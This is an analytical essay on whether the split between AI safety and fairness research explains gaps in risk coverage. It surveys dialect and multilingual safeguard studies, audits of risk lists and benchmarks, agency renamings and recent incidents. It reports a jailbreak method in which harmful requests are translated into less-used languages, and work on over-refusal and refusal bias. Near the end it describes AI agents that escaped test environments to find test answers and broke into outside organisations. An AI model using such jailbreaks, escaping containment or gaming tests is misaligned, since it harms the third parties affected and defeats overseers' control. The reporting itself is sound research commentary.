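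Kim and colleagues conclude that filters wrongly associate marginalised dialects with toxicity, but NSFW-T flagged Jamaican English about half as often as standard English. The largest effect also needs caution, because the same program scored the harmless Chicano prompts as only slightly more similar to their originals (0.61) than two different harmless prompts were to each other (0.56). The prompts' meaning seemed to have survived when another model translated them back, but no native speakers wrote or checked them.

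Kim and colleagues trained their own filters on different mixtures of standard English and dialect. A filter trained only on standard English averaged 95 per cent accuracy, but 68 per cent for its worst group. When just 1 per cent of the training examples were in dialect, the difference in false alarms almost vanished, and overall accuracy rose. When dialect examples were even scarcer, sampling the groups equally produced most of the improvement, and the worst-group training that Sagawa and colleagues had used on bird pictures added little. These filters had an easier task than real ones, because they were trained and tested on the same kind of machine-generated dialect.

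Their results for safeguards built into the image generator show a trade-off that is harder to resolve. One safeguard, PromptGuard, seemed to spoil 20 per cent of harmless images when the prompt was in standard English and 40 to 50 per cent when it was in dialect. Another, Safe Latent Diffusion, spoiled fewer than 1 per cent in standard English or any dialect, and Kim and colleagues call it robust. Someone who looked only at equal treatment would choose Safe Latent Diffusion, but it blocked far fewer harmful images. Among dialect prompts that produced harmful images without a safeguard, 54 to 88 per cent still did so with Safe Latent Diffusion, depending on the dialect and on which program judged the image, compared with 1 to 15 per cent with PromptGuard.

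Dialect can also put people at a disadvantage earlier, while developers are training a language model. Developers often use a reward model, a second program that scores possible answers to teach the language model what people prefer. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models matched human preferences about 4 per cent less accurately for texts in African American Language than for texts in mainstream white English, and often gave the African American Language texts lower scores. A team training a model to be helpful and harmless could therefore also train it, unintentionally, to avoid a dialect.

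### Safeguards in other languages

Language models learn to refuse dangerous requests mostly from English examples. According to *LSR* (2026), which tests safeguards in West African languages, an earlier study found that training on human feedback cut harmful output by about 45 per cent in widely used languages but only 20 per cent in less-used ones.

Whether this counts as a conflict depends on how one measures harm. Suppose a model gave harmful answers to 10 per cent of requests in both English and Hausa before safety training. Afterwards the rates would be 5.5 per cent in English and 8 per cent in Hausa. Hausa speakers would be better off, and the model would have improved by the worst-case formula for robustness. But a fairness researcher who measures gaps would say that safety training created a disparity of 2.5 percentage points.

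Weaker safeguards in less-used languages also concern security researchers, because an attacker can choose the language. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites an early test in which translating harmful requests into less-used languages got past GPT-4's safeguards up to 79 per cent of the time, compared with under 15 per cent for widely used ones. Strong safeguards in English do little to protect English speakers if an attacker can ask in another language and translate the answer.

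A joint test by government AI institutes found a smaller gap between English and other languages. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) gave two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, harmful and harmless requests in ten languages, and had people judge the answers. Safeguards were generally slightly weaker in other languages than in English, by up to about 10 to 15 per cent. The models did worse against deliberate attempts to get round the safeguards. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, only about half of the responses to such attempts were acceptable for at least one of the models. But both models protected personal information less well in English than in the best of the other languages.

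The institutes' human judges disagreed with an AI judge on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers and 15.0 per cent of the Telugu ones. The AI judge often accepted an answer because it opened with a warning, even though the answer then helped with the harmful request. Automated tests may therefore misjudge safeguards most in the languages where developers know least about them.

Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) found in *Who Pays More for Safety?* that weaker protection often did not mean fewer needless refusals. They compared four open models with copies whose tendency to refuse had been removed, using harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer program. They translated the questions from English into five other languages and asked another AI model to judge which answer was more helpful. The "safety cost" in a language is the share of questions for which the judge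 preferred the altered copy. If that happened for 40 of 100 questions in Korean and 30 of 100 in English, the safety cost would be 10 percentage points higher in Korean.

In most cases the safeguards reduced the models' usefulness more outside English, and they also protected less against harmful requests in most other languages. Yoon and colleagues call this a "double penalty". Refusals explained only part of the lost usefulness. On two of the three sets of questions, the models with safeguards refused hardly more often than the copies without them, but their answers were less detailed and less useful, which a test that counted only refusals would have missed.

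There were exceptions. Llama 3.3 treated the languages more equally than two of the other models, and Thai, the only one of the five it officially supports, got slightly more protection than English with slightly greater drawbacks. Qwen3's safeguards had few drawbacks in some languages, but only because they barely worked there. The copies are an imperfect stand-in for models that never had safety training, though Yoon and colleagues repeated the comparison with models they trained themselves.

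### Conflicts that depend on the model and the measure

Safeguards can also treat people unequally in ways that some would defend. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) inserted each of 41 groups into 800 requests for hateful or demeaning text, making 32,800 prompts. The three models tested refused more often when the target was Mexican, Jewish, Muslim or transgender than when it was American, French, Taoist or male. The one exception was GPT-4o, which showed no significant difference for gender.

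Khorramrouz and Levy call this a bias and want more equal protection. Another fairness researcher might answer that the models are right to take most care over the groups that face the most abuse. Both could accept the measured refusal rates and still disagree, so the dispute is about values. A model that refused every such request would satisfy both of them, but one that complied equally often for every group would satisfy only someone who cared solely about the gap in refusal rates.

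Other experiments do not show that safety training generally makes models more biased or less biased. *BiasFreeBench* (2025) reports that a training method with an explicit limit on harmful output often scored poorly on its measure of freedom from bias. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) adjusted several models for new tasks and found that safety and lower bias generally went together. But Gemma became more biased as it became safer, and Mistral became less biased as it became less safe. A developer who tested only one of these two models could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

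Removing safeguards may also make a model treat dialect speakers worse. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compared the ordinary and uncensored versions of a small Llama model on questions in African American English. Accuracy hardly changed, but the uncensored model's answers scored 11 per cent higher for ease of reading. The paper interprets this as a stronger tendency to talk down to speakers of the dialect. The comparison covers only questions in that dialect, so it can't rule out that the uncensored model writes more plainly for everyone.

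None of these experiments tests whether separation between the communities causes the conflicts. Such a test would give some teams a fairness specialist and others none, then compare the filters they built. Conflicts also arise within a single community. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) tried four ways of reducing bias on ten language models and found that a fix for one kind, such as gender bias, often worsened another, such as racial or religious bias. A team of only fairness researchers could cause this problem, and would notice it only if they tested for biases they had not set out to fix.

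## What audits of risk coverage show

People who want the AI communities to work more closely together often say that the separation leaves coverage gaps, risks that research, tests and rules mostly miss. To show that the separation causes a gap, they would have to establish four things:

1. The gap exists. Someone has looked across the whole field, and not only in one document or at one conference, and found little on the risk.
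2. It lies where the communities' scopes fail to meet. If safety researchers neglect a risk in the middle of their own subject, their distance from fairness researchers can hardly be the reason.
3. It narrows when the communities connect, for example after a company merges its safety and ethics teams.
4. Other explanations fit less well. The risk may be expensive to study, embarrassing to the companies that could study it, hard to measure or politically awkward.

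The papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected help show what the second condition requires. Only the safety papers discuss machine unlearning, which removes unwanted knowledge from a trained model. Only the ethics papers discuss intersectional fairness, which concerns people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. Both fields could therefore miss the question of whether unlearning makes a model worse for such people. Other risks each have a field that studies them. Software that manages workers is discussed mostly in ethics papers, and hidden "backdoors" in models only in safety papers.

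### The AI Risk Repository

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) presents the largest audit of risk lists, a public database built from documents that each propose a general classification of AI risks. *Repository Update* (MIT AI Risk Repository, 2025) added nine documents and about 200 risks. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents, sorted into 24 categories.

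Documents mention eight of the 24 categories on average, with a range of one to 20. Coverage was similar in the first version, where documents mentioned an average of 34 per cent of 23 categories, according to ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*.

| Category of risk | Share of documents that mention it |
|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% |
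| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 60% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 49% |
| Weaknesses in AI systems and attacks on them | 34% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 16% |
| Loss of a shared sense of reality | 16% |
| Multi-agent risks | 7% |
| AI welfare and rights | 3% |

Slattery and colleagues place the two rarest categories, multi-agent risks and AI welfare, under AI system safety, so neither falls between communities. Multi-agent risks arise when AI systems collude, come into conflict or fail to coordinate. AI welfare concerns the treatment of AI systems that might have feelings. Both subjects are fairly new, which may be enough to explain why few lists include them.

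The Repository's table of what each document mentions allows a more direct check of the second condition. Of the 45 lists that mention discrimination, 21 also mention AI pursuing its own goals, as do 14 of the 27 lists that don't mention discrimination. (Two documents contained nothing that fitted the categories.) If people who write about fairness ignored safety, few of the 45 would mention AI pursuing its own goals. Eleven lists mention discrimination, AI pursuing its own goals and attacks on AI systems.

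The lists still show a faint sign of separation between discrimination and runaway goals. Long lists mention more risks of every kind, so almost any two risks should tend to appear together, but these two don't. By contrast, 34 of the 45 lists that mention discrimination also mention privacy, compared with seven of the other 27.

These figures count every mention of a risk, however brief, and the Repository doesn't record how likely or severe each risk is. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) begins to provide this information with 272 experts' ratings of 24 risks, though it warns that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their colleagues.

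A bigger limitation is that Slattery and colleagues derived the categories from the documents they reviewed, so the Repository can't reveal a risk that all of those documents missed. They also excluded documents about a single kind of risk, which is where specialists publish most of their work. The Repository is therefore good evidence of gaps in lists of risks, but poor evidence of gaps in the field as a whole.

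The same caution applies when other audits borrow these categories. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) finds that 63.3 per cent of 684 federal documents do not address competitive dynamics, the danger that developers in a race will release unsafe systems. But the other 251 documents address it, and a good rule on racing matters more to a government than a mention in every document.

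### One list's gap and the whole field's

Three of the Repository's documents show how far the two kinds of gap can differ: Jiaming Ji and colleagues' 2023 survey of AI alignment, Shelby and colleagues' classification of harms, and Nahema Marchal and colleagues' 2024 study of how people misuse generative AI.

| Document | Categories it mentions | Categories it adds to those above |
|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues, on alignment | 3 | 3 |
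| Shelby and colleagues, on social harms | 10 | 10 |
| Marchal and colleagues, on misuse | 6 | 3 |
| All three together | 16 | |

On average, each document mentions about six of the 24 categories (26 per cent), and together they mention 16 (67 per cent). A 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues deals only with multi-agent risks, so including it lowers the average to five, even though it widens the field's total coverage to 17 categories.

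Lists of risks alone don't show whether the field neglects a risk. Silva and Oduro sorted papers from ten conferences by main subject and found 205 on systems that serve some groups worse than others, 19 on multi-agent safety and one on AI welfare. Unequal performance is therefore rare in lists of risks but well studied. Multi-agent risks and AI welfare are scarce in both the lists and the papers, although philosophers who write about AI welfare seldom publish at these conferences.

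This example supports the best defence of separate communities. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) sets out the argument that a community whose members pursue different approaches covers ground that no individual could. Philosophers of science call this the division of cognitive labour. Early agreement can cause researchers to abandon a correct theory. Evidence against the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers once convinced so many researchers that work on it nearly stopped, and the theory turned out to be right. If fairness researchers had adopted safety researchers' priorities, or the reverse, work on one set of risks might have nearly stopped too.

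This benefit, like those Galison sees in separation, depends on groups sharing their results. The paper relies on a 2004 proof by Lu Hong and Scott Page that a varied group of problem solvers can outperform a group of the best individuals, because one member can continue from where another got stuck. A hospital that checks its chatbot only against Ji and colleagues' list will consider three categories of risk, and the other lists can't help its patients unless someone at the hospital knows about them.

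### What safety tests measure

A risk can appear on every list and still go untested. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) found significant gaps in how people evaluated generative AI, and proposed building new tests and adapting old ones. The paper argued that the gaps could be closed, but that this might require people to settle who was responsible for what. Later audits have quantified the gaps.

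*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared six public benchmarks with the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act. The code names 13 capabilities and nine tendencies that developers of the most powerful models should assess. A language model matched 194,955 questions from the benchmarks to these capabilities and tendencies. More than 56,000 questions dealt with discriminatory bias, 31 with cyberattacks, 17 with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and five with autonomy. None dealt with evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research.

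The zeros apply only to these six benchmarks. Nearly 60 per cent of the questions came from MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge. Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks because they thought these had little to do with safety, although automated AI research consists largely of coding. They also left out SecureBio, a test that both OpenAI and Anthropic used, according to their own survey. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) took 1,188 test items from 19 existing safety benchmarks and organised them under the code's four systemic risks, including loss of control.

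The pattern also doesn't fit the second condition. Bias, the fairness community's main subject, is among the best-covered topics, while the missing topics are the ones safety researchers care about most. The gap is between safety research and the general exams developers like to report scores on.

Silva and Oduro found something similar in safety research itself, where only 28 of 2,182 papers were mainly about controlling untrustworthy models, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Contact with fairness researchers would not obviously have produced more such papers. Much of the work on these topics appears in reports by companies and institutes, which a study of conference papers leaves out.

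Silva and Oduro's findings on race fit the second condition better. Only eight of the safety papers mentioned race in their abstracts, six of them in passing. Another 254 papers in the study focused on race, but only three described racial harm in the language of safety. Silva and Oduro counted safety language separately because their definitions classify most work on social bias as ethics. The count shows that the two fields describe harm differently, but researchers do study racial harm, as the 254 papers show.

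The audit that comes closest to testing the second condition is by Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, who sorted 210 safety benchmarks by how well people already understood the risks:

- 170 test known risks in predetermined ways, such as a fixed list of harmful requests.
- 33 search for new forms of a known type of failure.
- Five test problems that other research had documented but safety evaluation had largely ignored, such as poor performance in unfamiliar conditions and harms that fall mainly on vulnerable groups.
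- Two look for risks that nobody had foreseen.

The count of five is weak evidence that knowledge from robustness and ethics research seldom reaches the people who build safety tests, because the category almost guarantees a small number. Once many safety benchmarks include a problem, it becomes a known risk, so the count excludes every successful case of borrowing. For example, the 170 already include some tests for bias, a subject that fairness researchers developed.

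They also found that only 72 of the 210 benchmarks state which risks they leave out, which matters for the division of labour. A narrow test does no harm if its users know it is narrow and add tests for the other risks, but most of these benchmarks don't state which risks those are.

Developers fix a set of harms in advance, and a benchmark measures how thoroughly testers search that set. Searching it more thoroughly won't reveal a harm that was left out, a problem that *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) calls the "threat-model coverage gap". In one current open model, prompts in other languages brought out harms that English benchmarks missed. Gaikwad wants evaluators who work in settings unlike the developers' own. They need not come from another research community, since a fairness researcher and a safety researcher who both test only in English could overlook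 the same harms.

### What developers publish

When companies release a model, they usually publish a model card or system card. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes these as accounts of a system's properties and risks. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 such release reports and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. It scored how much detail each gave on seven subjects, from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for an evaluation that readers could fully understand.

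Developers scored 0.77 on average and outsiders 2.64. The comparison probably overstates the outsiders' lead, because Reuel and colleagues found outside evaluations by searching for published work on each subject, whereas a release report scored zero for every subject it left out. Still, the scores show a division of labour in which outsiders supply much of the detailed evidence on bias, offensive content and unequal performance.

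Outside researchers can't fill every gap in the release reports. Only 15 of the 186 reports mentioned the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content, and there were almost no outside studies of the subject either. Researchers can test a released model for bias, but they can't work out from its answers how many people labelled its training data or what those people earned. Of all the gaps these audits found, this is the one most plausibly shared by the whole field.

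Separation between research communities is a poor explanation for gaps in risk coverage. Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One said that evaluations happen if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said that the political climate had led their company to play down bias, and another said that companies avoided reporting their environmental impact because they didn't want to look bad. Others mentioned a lack of staff and of good measures.

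Changes over time support the same conclusion. Meta reported in detail on bias in its OPT model and the first two versions of Llama, but mentioned it only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Meta had already tested for bias, so it can't have been unaware of the subject. The general decline may not last, however. The average score for bias fell as low as 0.23 in the third quarter of 2024 but reached 1.09 a year later, though that last quarter included only 11 models.

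Other audits of documentation find that safety and fairness receive similar coverage. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. About 65 per cent mentioned safety evaluation and 60 per cent mentioned bias and fairness, both often superficially. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found words about information security in the cards of 288 models, about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers in 256, and about harmful bias in 183. Whether a card used such words depended more on the model's developer than on its popularity.

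Companies also publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Schaffelder, Campos and Papadatos, 2025) scored 12 of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company that adopted every leading practice its competitors already use would score 54 per cent, three times the median. A typical company could therefore fill many of the gaps in its framework by copying competitors, though none of the 12 offers a model for the remaining 46 per cent. A language barrier between communities probably did not cause these gaps, since all 12 documents address the same kind of risk in similar terms.

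Discrimination is a more plausible case. Silva and Oduro point out that most of these frameworks set no threshold at which unequal treatment of racial groups would oblige a company to act. They note two exceptions: under NVIDIA's framework, "unlawful discrimination at scale" goes to an independent ethics committee, and Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use. Google DeepMind has also widened its framework, but the additions that the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* lists are all safety concerns, namely manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company. The omission of discrimination matches the boundary between safety and fairness research, but it may be deliberate, since the frameworks are meant for catastrophes and a company can deal with discrimination elsewhere.

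### Scoring the audits

| Audit | Does the gap exist? | Is it where scopes fail to meet? | Does it narrow with contact? | Do other explanations fit less well? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slattery and colleagues: 74 documents | In single documents | Faint sign | Not tested | Not tested |
| Prandi and colleagues: 6 benchmarks | In these benchmarks | No | Not tested | Not tested |
| Silva and Oduro: 69,290 papers | At these conferences | For race, partly; for control and biological risk, no | Not tested | Not tested |
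| Yu and colleagues: 210 benchmarks | Yes | Partly | Not tested | Not tested |
| Gaikwad: one model | In English benchmarks | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Reuel and colleagues: 434 reports and other sources | Yes, most clearly for data workers | No | Not tested | No |
| Schaffelder and colleagues: 12 frameworks | Yes | No | Not tested | Not tested |

Only Reuel and colleagues asked developers for their reasons, and the answers favoured the rival explanations. Other work also supports each of these explanations. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that the companies best placed to monitor deployed systems have economic and reputational reasons to play down the risks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that developers' average transparency score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year, and suggests that large companies want to avoid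 the bottom of the ranking but gain little from reaching the top.

Technical difficulty matters as well. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues) starts from the problem that fairness depends on context, but the developer of a general-purpose model often doesn't know how people will use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes the main gaps in evidence about AI systems' reliability to the difficulty of evaluating the systems, and notes that some failures may appear only in real use.

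Even if these explanations are correct, the separation between safety and ethics work could also contribute. A company under pressure to cut costs will find it easier to drop bias tests if its safety team sees them as another team's job. Researchers could test for this effect by comparing what companies published before and after they merged or split their safety and ethics teams. They would also need a comparison group of similar companies that didn't reorganize these teams, because the political climate was changing for everyone.

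The cause matters because it determines the remedy. A joint workshop may be enough if the people who build safety tests haven't heard of a problem that ethics researchers documented years ago. But if a company keeps quiet about its data workers because the facts would embarrass it, teaching its researchers the fairness community's terms would not get those workers into the next system card.

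## Incidents and mandates that crossed the boundaries

Governments can make a company examine a risk it would rather ignore, but only if a public body is responsible for that risk. In 2025 the British and American governments renamed the institutes they had set up to study AI safety, and the EU completed a code that specifies which risks developers should assess. Afterwards, a chatbot produced a great many sexual images, and AI agents that had left their test environments committed break-ins. If the choice of word determines who is responsible for a risk, duties should change after the wording does, and bodies that choose different words should end up with different duties.

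A handful of cases can't show how often this happens. These are well known because a minister announced a change or something went wrong in public. A risk that everybody overlooked would leave no such record. The cases can still disprove a general claim, since one body whose work doesn't follow from its name is enough to refute the idea that a body's name always determines its remit.

### From "safety" to "security" in Britain

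The UK's AI Safety Institute began in November 2023 with a remit that covered security, safety and fairness. Its founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), put both safety and security in scope. It listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the subjects of the first evaluations, alongside misuse, weak safeguards and loss of control.

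The institute did test for bias. In one experiment (AI Safety Institute, 2024), a language model played a teenager's friend and gave career advice. When the teenager liked French and history and had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93 per cent of the time and a historian 4 per cent. When the parents were less affluent, it recommended becoming a diplomat 13 per cent of the time and a historian 74 per cent.

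Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", yet Kyle also said that its work "won't change". Ten days later he told Parliament that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on" (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

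The founding paper contradicts Kyle's "always". But his other two claims are compatible with each other if the institute had already moved away from bias, and there are signs that it had. In February 2024 it planned to follow the career experiment with work on how AI affects people's psychology and beliefs. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists no blog post with a title about bias between then and the renaming. So the new name probably confirmed a change that had begun a year earlier. The renaming still mattered, because anyone at the institute who wanted to return to bias would now have to argue with a minister.

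Despite its name, the AI Security Institute works on more than what security researchers study. Its *Our Research Agenda* covers six areas: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. The last two include disruption of the labour market and the emotional bonds people form with chatbots, neither of which is an attack on a computer system. In February 2026 the institute announced grants for 60 alignment projects, from a fund that had reached £27 million including partners' contributions.

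Critics expected the institute to change more sharply than it did. The AI Now Institute, in its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), interpreted the partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory as a move towards military and national security uses of AI. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The institute did move closer to the security services, but it kept its focus on loss of control, the safety community's main worry, while dropping its focus on bias, the fairness community's main worry.

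Kyle (2025) assured the chair of the Commons science committee in a letter that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance. The challenge started in 2023 with a little over £465,000 for four projects, according to DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025). All four found bias. One team asked language models to rank nearly identical CVs under different names, and one model favoured women for a job in human resources and men for one in software engineering. But the scheme ended in March 2025, the month after Kyle's letter, so it was poorly suited to taking over a permanent responsibility.

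In July 2026 the UK government broke up DSIT. *Machinery of Government changes* assigns the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office, online safety to the culture department and the equality office to the housing ministry, but lists no successor for the work on AI bias. One of these departments may have inherited it. If none did, the cause is the reorganisation, which had little to do with the word "security".

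### An American centre with neither word

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name without replacing it with "security". The tasks listed in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) include testing models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", looking for backdoors in foreign systems, and guarding American companies against "burdensome" foreign regulation, but none concerns discrimination.

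Here too the content changed before the name. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that the institute's parent agency had sent its outside partners a new agreement that no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or AI fairness, and made reducing "ideological bias" a priority. The agreement still used the word "bias", but the administration was worried about models that lean to the political left, not about discrimination. CAISI later raised a similar concern about foreign models, reporting in September 2025 that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as American models did.

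Despite their different names, the British and American bodies still do some of the same work. In July 2026 they jointly tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models. The international network they belong to began in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. It now has a name that governments are unlikely to find controversial, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

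### Discrimination in the European code

The EU kept both words. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, has a chapter called "Safety and Security" for developers of the most powerful models. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers
- loss of control
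- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

The first draft, in November 2024, had also listed large-scale discrimination among the main systemic risks. The third, in March 2025, moved it to a list of further risks that developers might consider. The final version requires developers to take non-discrimination into account when they look for other systemic risks, but they need to assess discrimination fully only if they decide that it is a systemic risk of their model.

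The AI Act's definition of a systemic risk explains part of this. It describes such a risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Helping someone make a pathogen fits that phrase well because weak models can't do it, but discrimination fits it badly because a simple program that ranks job applicants can discriminate as much as a powerful one. However, the Act's preamble names harmful bias and discrimination among the systemic risks, and the definition also covers effects on fundamental rights, so the drafters could have kept discrimination on the main list without changing the law.

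Lobbying is another possible reason. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in 2025 that model developers had privileged access to the drafting. Such access would give developers an opportunity to influence the text, but it doesn't show that they used it to move discrimination. The Commission hasn't abandoned the subject. When enforcement began in August 2026, its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* listed threats to fundamental rights alongside the four mandatory risks.

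| Body or text | Word chosen in 2025 | What happened to discrimination | What stayed central |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Security | Outside its focus | Misuse, loss of control, influence on people |
| US centre | Standards and innovation | Not among its tasks | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, foreign models |
| EU code | Safety and security | Moved off the main list | The four mandatory risks |

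Discrimination lost ground as a concern under all three headings within six months, even in the last row, where the EU kept "safety", the broadest of these terms. This suggests a common cause other than the wording, and politics is the obvious candidate. In the week of the British renaming, the US vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Fortune (2025) found a very similar tone in Kyle's announcement, which presented the renaming as a way to grow the economy and came with a new agreement between the government and Anthropic.

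Politics can't be the whole explanation, since the EU had less reason than Britain to please Washington. Officials in all three places may simply have thought catastrophic risks more urgent as models improved. Either way, they knew what discrimination was and decided to put other things first, so clearer terminology would not have kept it a priority.

### Sexual images of real people

People have used AI to make fake pornography of real women since at least 2017. In 2019 the company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and classed 96 per cent of them as non-consensual pornography. Soon anyone could use an app to "undress" a person in a photograph, and in 2023 schoolgirls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo found that boys had done this with pictures of them.

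The practice became a political crisis at the end of 2025, when users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs that others had posted. Grok posted the results in public replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. In January 2026 the British regulator Ofcom and the European Commission each opened an investigation into X.

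EU lawmakers then banned AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. They added the ban to the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that also postponed much of the AI Act. The amendments took effect in July 2026, and the ban has applied since 2 December.

Several groups of researchers had studied the risk. It fit under interpersonal harms in Shelby and colleagues' classification of social harms. Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt reported at the fairness conference FAccT in 2025 that they had found nearly 35,000 downloadable tools for making deepfake images of particular people, 96 per cent of whom were women. Cassidy Gibson and colleagues presented a study of 20 "nudification" websites at USENIX Security the same year. Marchal and colleagues had included such images in their study of misuse. Lawyers and women's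 groups had campaigned on the subject for longer than any of these researchers had studied it.

Britain's AI Security Institute had also taken on part of this problem. The press release about its renaming gave AI-made child sexual abuse images to a new criminal misuse team, and its staff later discussed realistic fake images as a criminal tool for deception and abuse. In December 2025, shortly before the Grok scandal, the institute published its approach to child abuse images. Its job advertisement *Research Scientist, Open Source Technical Safeguards* lists intimate images of adults among the concerns of another team, societal resilience. The institute does not focus on bias, but it studies this harm, which falls overwhelmingly on women, because the government classes it as a crime.

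The term "deep fake" may have delayed a ban on fake nude images. The original AI Act dealt with such images mainly as "deep fakes", which it defined as content that would falsely appear authentic, and it required people who publish them to disclose that they are artificial. Disclosure makes sense for a forged speech by a politician, where the harm comes from deception, but a woman whose colleagues pass round a fake nude picture of her is humiliated even if every copy is labelled. Lawmakers would probably have thought of a ban sooner if they had started from the word "abuse".

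The code of practice already named non-consensual intimate images among the further risks that developers should consider. xAI, the company behind Grok, signed the code's "Safety and Security" chapter in the summer of 2025 and around the same time launched an image generator with a "spicy" mode. When the scandal broke, its first response on X was to restrict image generation to paying subscribers. xAI made this commercial choice even though it already had a description of the risk.

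The Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act's rules on powerful models, so it investigated X under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. It could do so because Grok posted its pictures on a very large platform. A small website that sent the same pictures privately to its customers would have been much harder to reach, and the ban covers those sites too. By July 2026 the Commission's enforcement plans included both sexually explicit material and cyber threats to public infrastructure (Fortune, 2026).

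### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The models were looking for the answers to their test. OpenAI called the breach "unprecedented", according to The Next Web. Anthropic then disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

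Such an incident concerns both security and safety researchers. For Hugging Face it was an intrusion like any other, but a safety researcher would call it a small loss of control, because the models pursued a high score in a way nobody wanted. Researchers were already studying this risk despite the overlap between the fields. In March 2026, four months before OpenAI's disclosure, the AI Security Institute published a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of their containers.

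The institute then had its own incident when its agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine cyber evaluation. It responded first as a security team would, describing changes to the security of its test environment on 1 October. Three weeks later it published a safety investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. Galison's theory would predict this kind of joint work, but the incident also shows that having both communities in one building is not enough to prevent an escape.

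The European Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July, Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Two days later, the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on their models. The companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the first requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they can't break out of, Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

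On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A company that has broken the rules could be fined up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

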